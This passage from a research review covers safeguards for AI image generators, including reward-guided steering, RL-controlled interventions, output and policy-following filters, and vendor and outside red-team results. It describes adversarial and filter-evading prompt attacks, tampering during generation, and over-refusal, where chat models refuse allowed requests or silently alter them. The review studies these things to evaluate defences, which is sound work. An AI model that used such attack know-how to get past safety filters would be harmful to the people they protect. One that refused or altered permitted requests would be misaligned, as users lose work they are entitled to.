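The older models in these experiments mix picture and noise in slightly different proportions, but the algebra is the same. Any error in ε̂ is multiplied by t/(1 − t), which is 9 at t = 0.9 and 0.11 at t = 0.1, so the estimate is poor early in sampling and good near the end. Applying r to this estimate has no mathematical guarantee, but it let the team start from a network that could already recognise objects, so they needed fewer labels.

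Bad pictures were a minority in four of the tasks, so a random sample for labelling contained many good pictures and few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models, each on all the bad pictures and a different random selection of the good ones, and multiplied their scores. Five scores of 0.95 give 0.77, but four of 0.95 and one of 0.1 give 0.08, so one low score is enough to make the product low. If all five models agreed, the product would be the fifth power of one score, which has the same effect as using one model with the steering strength ω set to 5. The team therefore gave single models five times the steering strength when comparing them with the group, so stronger steering alone does not explain the group's advantage.

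In the fifth task, the model had learned to draw tench, a kind of fish, from photographs of anglers holding up their catch, and 68.6 per cent of its pictures were bad because they showed a human face. The team labelled ten good and ten bad pictures, trained a reward model on them, used it to generate new pictures, and labelled ten more of each kind from those for the next round. The share with faces fell to 17.8 per cent after the first round, 7.5 after the second and 2.2 after the third. When the team labelled the same total number of pictures at once, 6.8 per cent still showed faces. The later rounds helped because their labels covered the mistakes that remained.

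The full method also repeats some denoising steps and, in several tasks, adjusts the estimated picture directly to raise its score. The table shows the share of unwanted pictures in each task.

| Unwanted feature | Labelling time | No censoring | One reward model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar on a handwritten 7 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 1.30% | 0.42% |
| Watermark on a church | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 3.02% | 0.76% |
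| Human face with a tench | Up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 17.8% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedroom | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 8.68% | 1.36% |
| Stray text in a photo of a person | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 7.10% | 1.24% |

The bedrooms were the hardest case because "broken" covers many faults, from bent walls to objects nobody could identify. They needed about 900 labels, and the full method cut the odds of a bad picture by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of more than 200 for the fish.

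Yoon and colleagues also compared steering with an ordinary output filter built from the same reward model. For the fish, after one round of labels, the filter passed 28.2 per cent of the pictures at a threshold of 0.5. If the system redraws until a picture passes, 32.0 per cent of the pictures it delivers would show faces, compared with 17.8 per cent under steering. If it refuses instead, only 9 per cent of requests (0.282 × 0.320) would end with a face, half the rate under steering, but 72 per cent would end with no picture. Steering is therefore the better choice unless a company can refuse that many requests.

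The experiments show that a few dozen bad examples are enough to suppress a narrow, visible feature. None of them involved an adversary, so it is still unknown whether the method would withstand people trying to bring the feature back. Only the last experiment used a text-to-image model, and it used a single harmless prompt. No task concerned sexual or violent content, for which "unwanted" is harder to define than it is for a watermark. The researchers did the labelling themselves and judged the variety of the remaining pictures by eye.

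### Steering only when the picture looks unsafe

Han and Lee's *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* does include adversarial prompts. Like Yoon and colleagues, they keep the image model frozen and estimate the finished picture midway through generation. A small network then sets how strongly to intervene, so that harmless pictures can stay nearly unchanged.

The estimates became reliable fairly late. The estimated picture's similarity to the final one was above 0.90 in all three tested models with 15 denoising steps left, and above 0.95 with 10 left.

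To score estimates, Han and Lee trained a probe, a network with about 0.4 million parameters, on 5,000 runs of the frozen model. The probe predicts the combined score of two existing detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, directly from the compressed picture. Decoding the estimates into pixels and running both detectors repeatedly for every picture would be slow.

A second small network, the policy, acts at every fifth step. It receives the probe's score, the step number and simple statistics of the unfinished picture, and it retains information from earlier steps. It outputs a number *a* between 0 and 1, the strength of the intervention.

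The system gets the direction of the intervention from the image model itself. It predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt and with a prompt that names unsafe concepts. Subtracting the first prediction from each of the other two gives the amount by which each prompt pushes every number in the picture. The system intervenes only where the two pushes have the same sign, and it treats the smaller push as the shared part. If the user's prompt pushes a number by +0.3 and the unsafe prompt by +0.2, the shared part is +0.2. If the user's prompt pushes it by −0.3 instead, the system leaves the number alone. The system then subtracts 3a times the shared part from the prediction. The model normally amplifies the push from the user's prompt 7.5 times, so even at full strength a single intervention cancels at most 40 per cent of the amplified push.

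Han and Lee trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions. The policy is rewarded each time the probe's score falls and penalized for strong interventions and for moving the picture far from its original course. When the picture is finished, the policy receives a further reward for beauty and match to the prompt, minus a penalty for unsafe content. The intermediate rewards mattered most for safety in the team's comparison of variants. Without them, the share of inappropriate pictures on standard prompts rose from 19 to 31 per cent.

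The main test used 647 new I2P prompts, plus adversarial versions that Han and Lee made with four published methods. The table shows the percentage of pictures that were inappropriate. SAFREE, a competing method, needs no training and weakens the unsafe parts of the prompt's encoding.

| Model and prompts | No safeguard | SAFREE | Han and Lee | Han and Lee, judged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, standard | 41 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
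| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 49 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, standard | 42 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 47 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, standard | 44 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adversarial | 52 | 23 | 19 | 18 |

The figures in the first three columns come from the detectors that guided the training, so they could be biased. The last column uses Q16, which was not used in training, and the results hardly change.

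The system reduced the odds of an inappropriate picture by a factor of about 3 on standard prompts and 3.5 to 4.7 on adversarial ones. Checking the picture could explain part of the larger reduction on adversarial prompts, since disguised wording does not hide what the model draws. It can't explain all of it, because SAFREE works on the prompt and shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The system's advantage over SAFREE is at most 4 percentage points, and about a fifth of the prompts still produced a flagged picture.

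Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Lee, Yoon and Kang also ran SAFREE on I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found 9 per cent of the pictures inappropriate, while Han and Lee found 21 per cent. The two teams used different detectors and selections of prompts.

In theory, a filter's recall can drop when another safeguard changes the pictures that reach it. Of the pictures that the detectors flagged, the probe missed 4 per cent of those from the frozen model and 6 per cent of those that the policy had steered. The loss of recall is small, but the miss rate rose by half. As Han and Lee acknowledge, the probe also misses the kinds of pictures that the detectors it learned from miss, so an output filter built on the same detectors would add less protection than its own recall suggests.

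Han and Lee also tested the safeguard against attackers who can tamper with the picture while the model is generating it. With the safeguard, 28 to 48 per cent of pictures were inappropriate, depending on how late the tampering came, compared with 60 per cent or more without it. Later tampering was harder to correct because fewer steps remained. This result matters little for a hosted service, where users cannot reach the unfinished picture. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could tamper with the picture, but could also switch the safeguard off.

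The safeguard slows generation and slightly lowers quality. Checking at every step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 4.35 seconds per picture and left 17 per cent of pictures inappropriate. Checking at every fifth step took 2.05 seconds and left 21 per cent, but at every sixth step the rate rose to 34 per cent. FID on harmless captions worsened from 14.4 to 15.8, a smaller increase than with any of the five rival methods.

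### Classifiers on the finished picture

An output filter checks the picture itself, which is the most direct evidence, and works the same way however the user worded the request. A filter that receives only pixels cannot account for the user's purpose, and it can detect only the kinds of harm it has learned. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* explains that a detector for sexual content cannot be adapted to detect self-harm or political extremism without new training.

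*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares filters on UnsafeBench, a collection of labelled pictures in nine harmful categories. The table gives some of the scores. Higher is better, and a dash means the comparison has no score. The first three filters are traditional classifiers and the others are vision-language models. SafeGuard-VL is the team's own filter.

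| Filter | Sexual | Violence | Hate | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 62.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 78.5 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 75.7 | 42.6 | 29.2 | – |
| Llama Guard | 44.6 | 13.2 | 0 | 22.7 |
| ShieldGemma2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 24.1 | 47.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B, a general model | 81.9 | 59.2 | 24.9 | 56.5 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 50.6 | 72.2 |

All seven filters did best on sexual content, and every filter with a score for hate did worst or nearly worst on that category. Safety training showed a similar gap between nudity and harassment, so training and filters may fail on the same kinds of content. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, outscored two specialised safety models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma2.

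### Filters that follow a written policy

Companies change their rules, and a picture that suits a medical textbook may not suit a children's app. A traditional classifier needs retraining when the rules change. A vision-language model can instead receive the current policy as text with each picture, but this works only if the model follows the policy.

Piao and colleagues trained SafeGuard-VL in two stages. It first learned to describe about 100,000 unsafe pictures in detail, because the base model tended to leave the harmful parts out of its captions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving the right verdict on a picture under a stated policy. They argue that training on verdicts alone makes a filter memorise one policy.

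To test this, the researchers took unsafe pictures and used an image editor to change only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the pictures under five policies written by the language model Gemini. The loosest policy permits all offensive expression short of threats, harassment and deception, and none of the pictures is unsafe under it. The strictest forbids even a kiss, and 59 per cent of the pictures are unsafe under it. A filter that relies on common sense will therefore fail under both of these policies.

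A later, larger test suggests that most filters do rely on something like that. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 pictures with an average of 7.55 policies each, written for settings such as social media, journalism and medical education. Nearly every picture was allowed under some of its policies and forbidden under others. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and fixed rules turned those facts into a verdict for each policy.

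The usual measures can hide a failure to follow the policy. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged pictures that are violations, so if half the cases are violations, a filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 67 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model, scored 66 this way on familiar kinds of policy, but it scored 2 on a paired score that Song and colleagues added to address the problem. The paired score gives credit only if a filter correctly changes its verdict on the same picture when the policy changes.

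| Filter | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement stage only | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – | – |

SafeGuard-VL's paired score of 4.0 is surprisingly low for a filter designed to follow changing policies. Song and colleagues tested a version without the first training stage, so the full system might do better.

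The filter PolicyShiftGuard was trained on matched pairs, each showing the same picture under one policy that forbids it and another that allows it. An extra term in the loss pushes the filter to give the picture a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the policy that forbids it. Because only the policy differs within a pair, the filter can't get both cases right just by detecting generally alarming content.

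PolicyShiftGuard-7B classified 86.3 per cent of cases correctly under the kinds of policy used in its training, but 69.9 per cent under new kinds of policy. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, reached 78.3 per cent on the new policies, though its paired score on them was lower (55.9 against 70.4). A company that rewrites its rules therefore has to measure its filter's recall and over-refusal again, even if the filter is designed to take the rules as input.

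## What developers measure when the layers run together

Laboratory experiments mostly test one safeguard at a time, on models anyone can download. A company's users face all of its safeguards at once, so the combined rates of leaks and over-refusals matter most to them. OpenAI has published such figures in its system cards since 2025. It tested its own products with its own automated graders, so it had better access than any outsider but also an interest in good results.

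### The cost of extra refusals

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. The chat model could refuse to start the generator, a prompt filter could stop the job, and an output filter could withhold the finished picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results for the two filters alone and for the filters combined with the chat model's refusals.

For the main test, OpenAI asked outside testers to get around the safeguards, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 0.955 to 0.971, but it also lowered the share of allowed requests that were not refused, from 0.941 to 0.856. OpenAI repeated the comparison on conversations generated automatically from its policies and on text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table gives the scores as failure rates.

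| Source of the prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Generated automatically | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

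On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model refused about 36 per cent of the violations that the filters had missed and about 9 per cent of the allowed requests that they had passed. It was only about four times as likely to refuse a missed violation as an allowed request. On the automatically generated prompts, the ratio was about 2.5. OpenAI does not give the number of forbidden and allowed requests behind the scores, so readers cannot calculate how many allowed requests the chat model refused for each violation it prevented.

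The chat model made the most difference to violent, abusive and hateful pictures. On the outside testers' prompts in that category, it cut unsafe output from 8.6 to 4.8 per cent and raised over-refusal from 8.3 to 20.5 per cent. It changed much less for erotic content, where unsafe output fell from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent and over-refusal rose from 8.8 to 11.6 per cent. OpenAI writes that it is hard to draw a clear line between harmful gore and the violence in fiction or documentary work, or between bullying and self-deprecating humour. A chat model that can't reliably tell these apart will refuse some acceptable requests along with the harmful ones.

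The real-world prompts led to unsafe output more often than the prompts from people who were trying to cause it, and the system refused almost none of the allowed real-world prompts. OpenAI offers no explanation. The system may refuse more of the testers' harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones, and it may miss ordinary users' forbidden requests because they are phrased casually. OpenAI chose the examples from across its safety categories, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate for all of ChatGPT's pictures.

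A company can also choose which errors a filter makes by moving its threshold. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children, and it tuned the classifier that recognises such photographs to treat doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97 per cent of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else. It mistook at least 20 per cent of the adults for children. The test set contained more children than adults. At the same error rates, if only one photograph in ten showed a child, about two thirds of the photographs labelled as children would show adults. OpenAI accepted these errors because it considered mistaking a child for an adult much worse.

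Both rates also depend on what the policy forbids. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures, subject to its other rules. Refusing to draw a politician at a desk, which was correct under the old policy, now counts as over-refusal. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes the launch as a move from blanket refusals towards rules aimed at real-world harm. After such a change, a company's leak rate can fall even if its system draws exactly the same pictures.

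### Two filters and a generator that avoids violations

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no over-refusal figures, but it shows in more detail how the layers combine. The company generated pictures from its adversarial prompts, had a grader pick out the violating ones, and then checked whether the prompt filter or the output filter would have caught each one. Because both filters judged the same set of violations, their misses can be compared case by case.

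OpenAI tested two modes. Instant mode, the standard one, draws what the prompt describes. Thinking mode first reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search, and OpenAI trained it to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Thinking mode produced so few violations on the first run of 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 pictures. OpenAI publishes how many each filter caught and how many only the prompt filter caught, and the remaining counts can be worked out by subtraction.

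| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the output filter only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Leak rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as instant mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, so violating images got through on almost the same share of prompts.

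The same counts show what the leak rate would have been with fewer safeguards.

| Filters in use | Leak rate, instant mode | Leak rate, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Output filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Without filters, thinking mode would cut leaks by 70 per cent. With only the output filter, it would still cut them by 45 per cent, but adding the prompt filter almost eliminates this benefit. Thinking mode and the prompt filter both seem to work best on openly forbidden requests, so a company that already has one gains less from adding the other.

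The leak counts are too small to rule out a real difference between the modes. Even if every picture were an independent trial, thinking mode's true leak rate could be anywhere from about 40 per cent lower than instant mode's to about 50 per cent higher. Repeated runs of the same prompts are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

Thinking mode clearly benefits users, because many requests that would otherwise end in an error message produce a harmless picture instead. The filters would block 21 per cent of these prompts in instant mode and 6 per cent in thinking mode. People whose innocent requests merely sound suspicious may also prefer a harmless picture to an error message. But OpenAI did not measure how often thinking mode changes requests that the policy allows. Such changes are a form of over-refusal that counting blocked pictures would not reveal.

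The filters may also have blocked some of the acceptable pictures. The grader found 2,427 acceptable pictures in instant mode, and OpenAI counts them all as safe output, including any that a filter would have withheld. A stricter filter could therefore only improve the published results. The two tests of GPT-4o's safeguards, with and without the chat model, show how much a table like this can leave out.

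### Whether the filters miss the same pictures

In instant mode the output filter missed 87 of 685 violations and the prompt filter missed 156. If they failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

87 × 156 / 685 ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, one filter missed 107 of 464 and the other missed 242. If those misses were independent, both filters would be expected to miss the same 56, and the actual number was 58.

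In instant mode, a developer who multiplied the miss rates would have expected about a quarter fewer leaks than occurred. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly one time in 20. The gap in thinking mode is far too small to distinguish from chance. The overlap is much smaller than in the invented example of two layers trained on the same labels, where it raised the leak rate more than eightfold.

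In instant mode, the prompt filter caught 69 per cent of the violations that the output filter missed, compared with 78 per cent of those that the output filter caught. In thinking mode, it caught 46 per cent of the violations that the output filter missed.

The two filters may make mostly different mistakes because one checks words and the other checks a picture. They may still use the same model. OpenAI uses a single safety reasoning model to check both the generator's inputs and its output, and it also runs separate text classifiers earlier. The card does not specify which of these checks make up the prompt filter in the table. If the prompt filter used the shared model, the result would suggest that checking two different kinds of evidence helps keep the filters from missing the same things, even when one model does both checks.

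The totals mix all kinds of content, which could make the overlap between the filters look larger or smaller than it is. If both filters often miss instructions for wrongdoing but rarely miss sexual content, their misses will coincide more often than the product of their overall miss rates, even if they are independent within each category. If each filter is strong where the other is weak, the totals will understate the overlap. Counts of joint misses for each category would settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

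### Why recall fell in thinking mode

Between instant mode and thinking mode, the output filter's recall fell from 87 to 77 per cent, and the prompt filter's recall fell from 77 to 48 per cent.

| Per 3,112 prompts | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the filters would catch | 658 | 182 |
| Violations the filters would miss | 27 | 26 |

Thinking mode removed 476 violations that the filters would have caught and about one that they would have missed. This fits the example of plain and odd violations, in which training removes the violations that are easy to recognise and leaves those that are hard for the filters as well. When a request openly describes a forbidden scene, the thinking model can change it and the prompt filter can block it, but a request that sounds innocent triggers neither response.

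The prompt filter may also have checked different text in the two modes. OpenAI's monitor checks the text that the image generator receives, and in thinking mode the model may have rewritten the prompt first. A rewritten prompt could seem more harmless than the original and still produce an image that violates policy.

A third possibility is that many of the 58 misses were not violations. Suppose the grader wrongly marked 0.8 per cent of acceptable pictures as violations, and the filters correctly passed all of these. That would create about 19 false violations in instant mode and 52 in thinking mode, because thinking mode produced far more acceptable pictures. Only 8 of the 27 misses in instant mode and 6 of the 58 in thinking mode would then be real, and the combined recall would be almost 99 per cent in both modes. The assumption would also explain most of the fall in the output filter's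 recall, and why the two leak rates are so close. It would leave much of the prompt filter's decline unexplained, since that filter's recall would still drop from 79 to 54 per cent.

Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes most random errors, but if the grader misapplies a rule, it will probably make the same mistake ten times. Violations that it wrongly passes are harder to notice than acceptable pictures that it wrongly flags, because they never enter the table. If the grader and both filters miss the same kind of violation, recall will look better than it is. The true leak rate could therefore be well below 0.87 per cent or well above it. People could check all 85 missed pictures for wrong flags in an afternoon, but to estimate how many violations the grader passed, they would need to look through a sample of the thousands of pictures it passed.

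These rates are also for a single attempt. The risk from a persistent user depends on whether the leaks are concentrated in a few prompts or spread over many, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. OpenAI ran each prompt more than twice on average in thinking mode, so it presumably knows whether the same few prompts leaked each time. It also suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of misuse.

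### Different layers for different content

In September 2026 OpenAI published results by category for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which has two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives the results for Sunburst. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of unsafe outcomes that the safeguards blocked.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating image shown | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
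| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
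| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Sexual content and hate have similar leak rates for different reasons. Nine out of ten sexual prompts end in a block, while nearly nine out of ten hate prompts end in an acceptable picture. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on the filters. If the filters blocked only 90 per cent of unsafe outcomes in both categories, the leak rate would be about 9 per cent for sexual prompts and 1.2 per cent for hate prompts.

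In laboratory experiments, safety training worked best on sexual content, which might suggest the opposite division. But OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked if its safeguards stopped it and the user saw no picture. That includes prompts stopped before the model drew anything, so the figures do not show that OpenAI's generator is bad at avoiding nudity. Sexual prompts may be easier to recognise from their wording. The test prompts may also be more direct in one category and more ambiguous in the other.

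Prompts about wrongdoing rarely end in an unsafe outcome, but the safeguards block only about 78 per cent of those outcomes, and the leak rate is the highest of any category. Safety training in the laboratory also did poorly on illegal activity. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram, so detecting it requires working out what the information is for.

Some of these rates are based on very few pictures. OpenAI does not state how many prompts each category contains, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with one leak for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The extremism results are consistent with only 39 prompts. Even with no leaks in 39 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

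As a baseline, OpenAI retested Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Sunburst's overall leak rate was 1.09 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, but the company notes that none of the differences in leak rates is statistically significant. The share of safe pictures did rise significantly, from 75.2 to 77.0 per cent. For hate, it rose from 82.7 to 87.7 per cent, while blocks fell by the same 5 points and the leak rate stayed at 0.36 per cent. As with thinking mode, the better generator mostly replaced blocked requests with safe pictures. The hate leak rate seems to rest on a single picture, so it could hardly have shown any further improvement.

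The baseline result also shows why figures from different cards may not be comparable. Images 2.0 leaked on 1.64 per cent of prompts in the September test, almost twice the 0.87 per cent that OpenAI had reported for its instant mode in April. The company may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters in between. Only the comparison within the September test can indicate whether the newer product is safer, and its result is inconclusive.

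OpenAI acknowledges that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and that the automatic labels may contain errors. A fixed set lets developers compare versions on the same requests. It becomes less informative the longer they use it, because they can fix the failures it reveals while users keep inventing new requests. New features also create cases that the old prompts don't cover. In November 2026, OpenAI added animated GIFs in Images 2.6. An animation can show an event that no single frame makes clear, so a filter's recall on still pictures is a poor guide to its recall on GIFs.

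### Google's model cards

Google describes a similar set of safeguards but publishes no comparable results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists filtering of the training data, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and safety filters around the product. The card for a later model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists the same safeguards.

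Both cards report image quality in great detail, but neither gives the share of violating images, the recall of any filter, a leak rate or a rate of over-refusal. Readers therefore can't estimate how often either of Google's models shows a picture that breaks its rules. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google compared five models on 16 measures, from text rendering to editing with doodles, and gave a margin of error for each score. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, it used Elo scores, which turn people's choices between pairs of pictures into a rating. The model scored 1,129 for visual quality and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 975, so raters would be expected to prefer Google's picture about 71 per cent of the time.

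Google tested for safety using automated and human evaluations during development, specialists who tried to find weaknesses, and evaluators from outside the team that built the model. Using outside evaluators is a useful precaution, but without the results, readers cannot tell how often the model failed. Google refers readers to the card for the underlying Gemini model for more on safety, but tests of a chat model's answers don't show how safe the pictures are. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation from outside Google, gives Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) a safe rate of 52 per cent on one public test.

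In a few cases, an expert on biological weapons judged pictures from Images 2.0 accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore added a special policy for such pictures and tested its safety model on 772 of them. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no figure for either.

### The missing measurement of preference training

More than three quarters of the adversarial prompts for Images 2.5 produced a safe picture, so most of the protection came from something other than blocking. The cards do not show how much came from preference training, and several other causes could have had the same effect.

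OpenAI removes some harmful material from the training data, so the generator may never have learned to draw certain scenes. A chat model may also have changed the request before the generator received it. Some adversarial prompts probably fail by accident, because a request disguised well enough to pass a filter may also lead the generator to draw the harmless scene that the words describe. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* credits "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main stage, with part of GPT-4o's visual fluency, but does not report how that training affected the rate of violating images.

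The cause matters because a company can change a prompt-rewriting instruction in a day, but removing a concept from the training data requires training a new model.

The comparison between instant and thinking mode comes closest to isolating the effect of training, but the two modes also differ in their reasoning and tools. Testing a generator before and after preference training, with both the filters and prompt rewriting switched off, would isolate that effect better. OpenAI and Google presumably still have their generators from before that training, so the test would require little more than generating a few thousand pictures.

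## What outside tests and incidents show about deployed systems

People outside a company can only send requests to the finished product and judge what it returns. They can't switch off its safeguards one at a time. But they choose their own prompts and judges, and they have no stake in the product doing well, though a security company may benefit from finding failures.

### Two commercial generators

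*A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, through their programming interfaces. The first test used 315 openly harmful prompts from T2ISafety, a public benchmark. The prompts covered eight categories, including violence, sexual content, public figures and intellectual property.

The team counted an outcome as safe if the system refused the prompt or an automatic judge found the picture harmless. By this measure, 52 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's outcomes were safe, compared with 40 per cent of Seedream's. Both refused about 21 per cent of the prompts, so the difference arose because the judge found Nano Banana Pro's pictures harmless more often.

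The same document's leaderboard lists 60.00 and 47.94 per cent for this test, without explaining why these differ from 52 and 40. The leaderboard figures equal 189 and 151 out of 315, so they probably count every prompt equally, while 52 and 40 are probably averages over categories of unequal size. The gap between the two scores is 12 points either way, too large to attribute to chance.

Unsafe rates were highest for disturbing prompts, at above 76 per cent, and violent prompts, at above 69 per cent. Refusals were most common for sexual prompts, where they reached 52 per cent. OpenAI's safeguards also block sexual prompts far more often than other prompts.

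The judge, ImageGuard, makes many mistakes itself. It is a vision-language model that Li, Shi and colleagues trained for their benchmark and describe in *T2ISafety* (2025). On three outside collections of labelled pictures, it had an F1 of about 0.7. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it would miss about 30 per cent of violations, and about 30 per cent of the pictures it flagged would be acceptable. Misses and false alarms could cancel out in the total number of violations, but they could also favour one generator if its pictures are harder to judge.

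For the second test, Ma and colleagues used adversarial prompts from two published attack methods, a simple one and a stronger one designed to get past filters. They took 100 prompts from each method for each of three kinds of content and tried each prompt once. A different model, Grok 4 Fast, judged the pictures. The table gives the percentage of requests with each outcome.

| Content and attack | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Harmful | Harmless | Seedream 4.5: refused | Harmful | Harmless |
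|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, simple | 3 | 3 | 94 | 22 | 4 | 74 |
| Nudity, stronger | 2 | 25 | 73 | 58 | 12 | 30 |
| Violence and gore, simple | 17 | 2 | 81 | 7 | 16 | 77 |
| Violence and gore, stronger | 10 | 25 | 65 | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| Hate, simple | 53 | 4 | 43 | 7 | 23 | 70 |
| Hate, stronger | 43 | 33 | 24 | 11 | 84 | 5 |

The headline worst-case safe rate is 54 per cent for Nano Banana Pro and 20 per cent for Seedream. Refusals don't count as safe in this test, although they did in the first. If they are included, the rates under the stronger attack are 72 and 62 per cent.

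The remaining difference comes entirely from the hate category. Seedream showed harmful pictures less often than Nano Banana Pro for nudity (12 per cent against 25) and for violence (19 against 25), though the violence gap could easily be due to chance. A company concerned mainly with nudity would therefore favour Seedream, contrary to the headline result.

### Which layer acted

Ma and colleagues attribute the results to two different strategies. They describe Nano Banana Pro's strategy as "implicit sanitization", meaning that it quietly draws a safer version of what the user asked for. They call Seedream's "block-or-leak" because it refuses many requests but tends to draw the harmful scene when a request gets through.

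One way to test this contrast is to look only at the pictures each system showed. Under the stronger attack, 26 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's pictures for nudity prompts were harmful, compared with 29 per cent of Seedream's, which is too close to suggest different strategies. The figures for violence, 28 and 44 per cent, fit the contrast better. For hate they were 58 and 94 per cent, but there it was Nano Banana Pro that blocked more, refusing 43 per cent of requests against Seedream's 11. The contrast describes some of the results well, but neither system has a single strategy across all content.

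Identifying which layer produced an outcome is even harder. A refusal may come from a chat model, a prompt filter or an output filter. A harmless picture may result from prompt rewriting, preference training or filtered training data, as with OpenAI's products, or the adversarial prompt may have failed by chance.

An attack can also fail by accident, without any safeguard stopping it, and the table suggests that such failures are common. Seedream drew harmless pictures for 70 per cent of the simple attack's hate prompts but for only 5 per cent of the stronger attack's. Ma and colleagues report that Seedream does little sanitizing, so most of the simple attack's harmless pictures probably came from prompts too weak to produce hateful imagery. Some of Nano Banana Pro's harmless pictures may have the same explanation.

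Ma and colleagues' evidence is useful for showing what users receive. It is weak evidence about preference training, because a system with a good prompt rewriter and a generator without preference training could produce the same table.

They also observed that both systems stopped nudity less reliably when it was not photographic or not the main subject. This would be expected of an output filter trained mostly on prominent, photographic examples. But a company may choose to allow nudity in art, in which case letting some of these pictures through would be correct under its policy.

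### Two benchmarks on open models

Researchers can test open models with the filters off, so any difference in safety must come from the model. T2ISafety, a test by Li and colleagues, covers fairness and privacy as well as toxic content. They gathered about 70,000 prompts from public collections, and ten annotators labelled 68,000 pictures. Two people judged each picture, and a third decided when they disagreed. The test uses 2,669 prompts, of which 1,787 concern toxic content such as sex, violence and hate.

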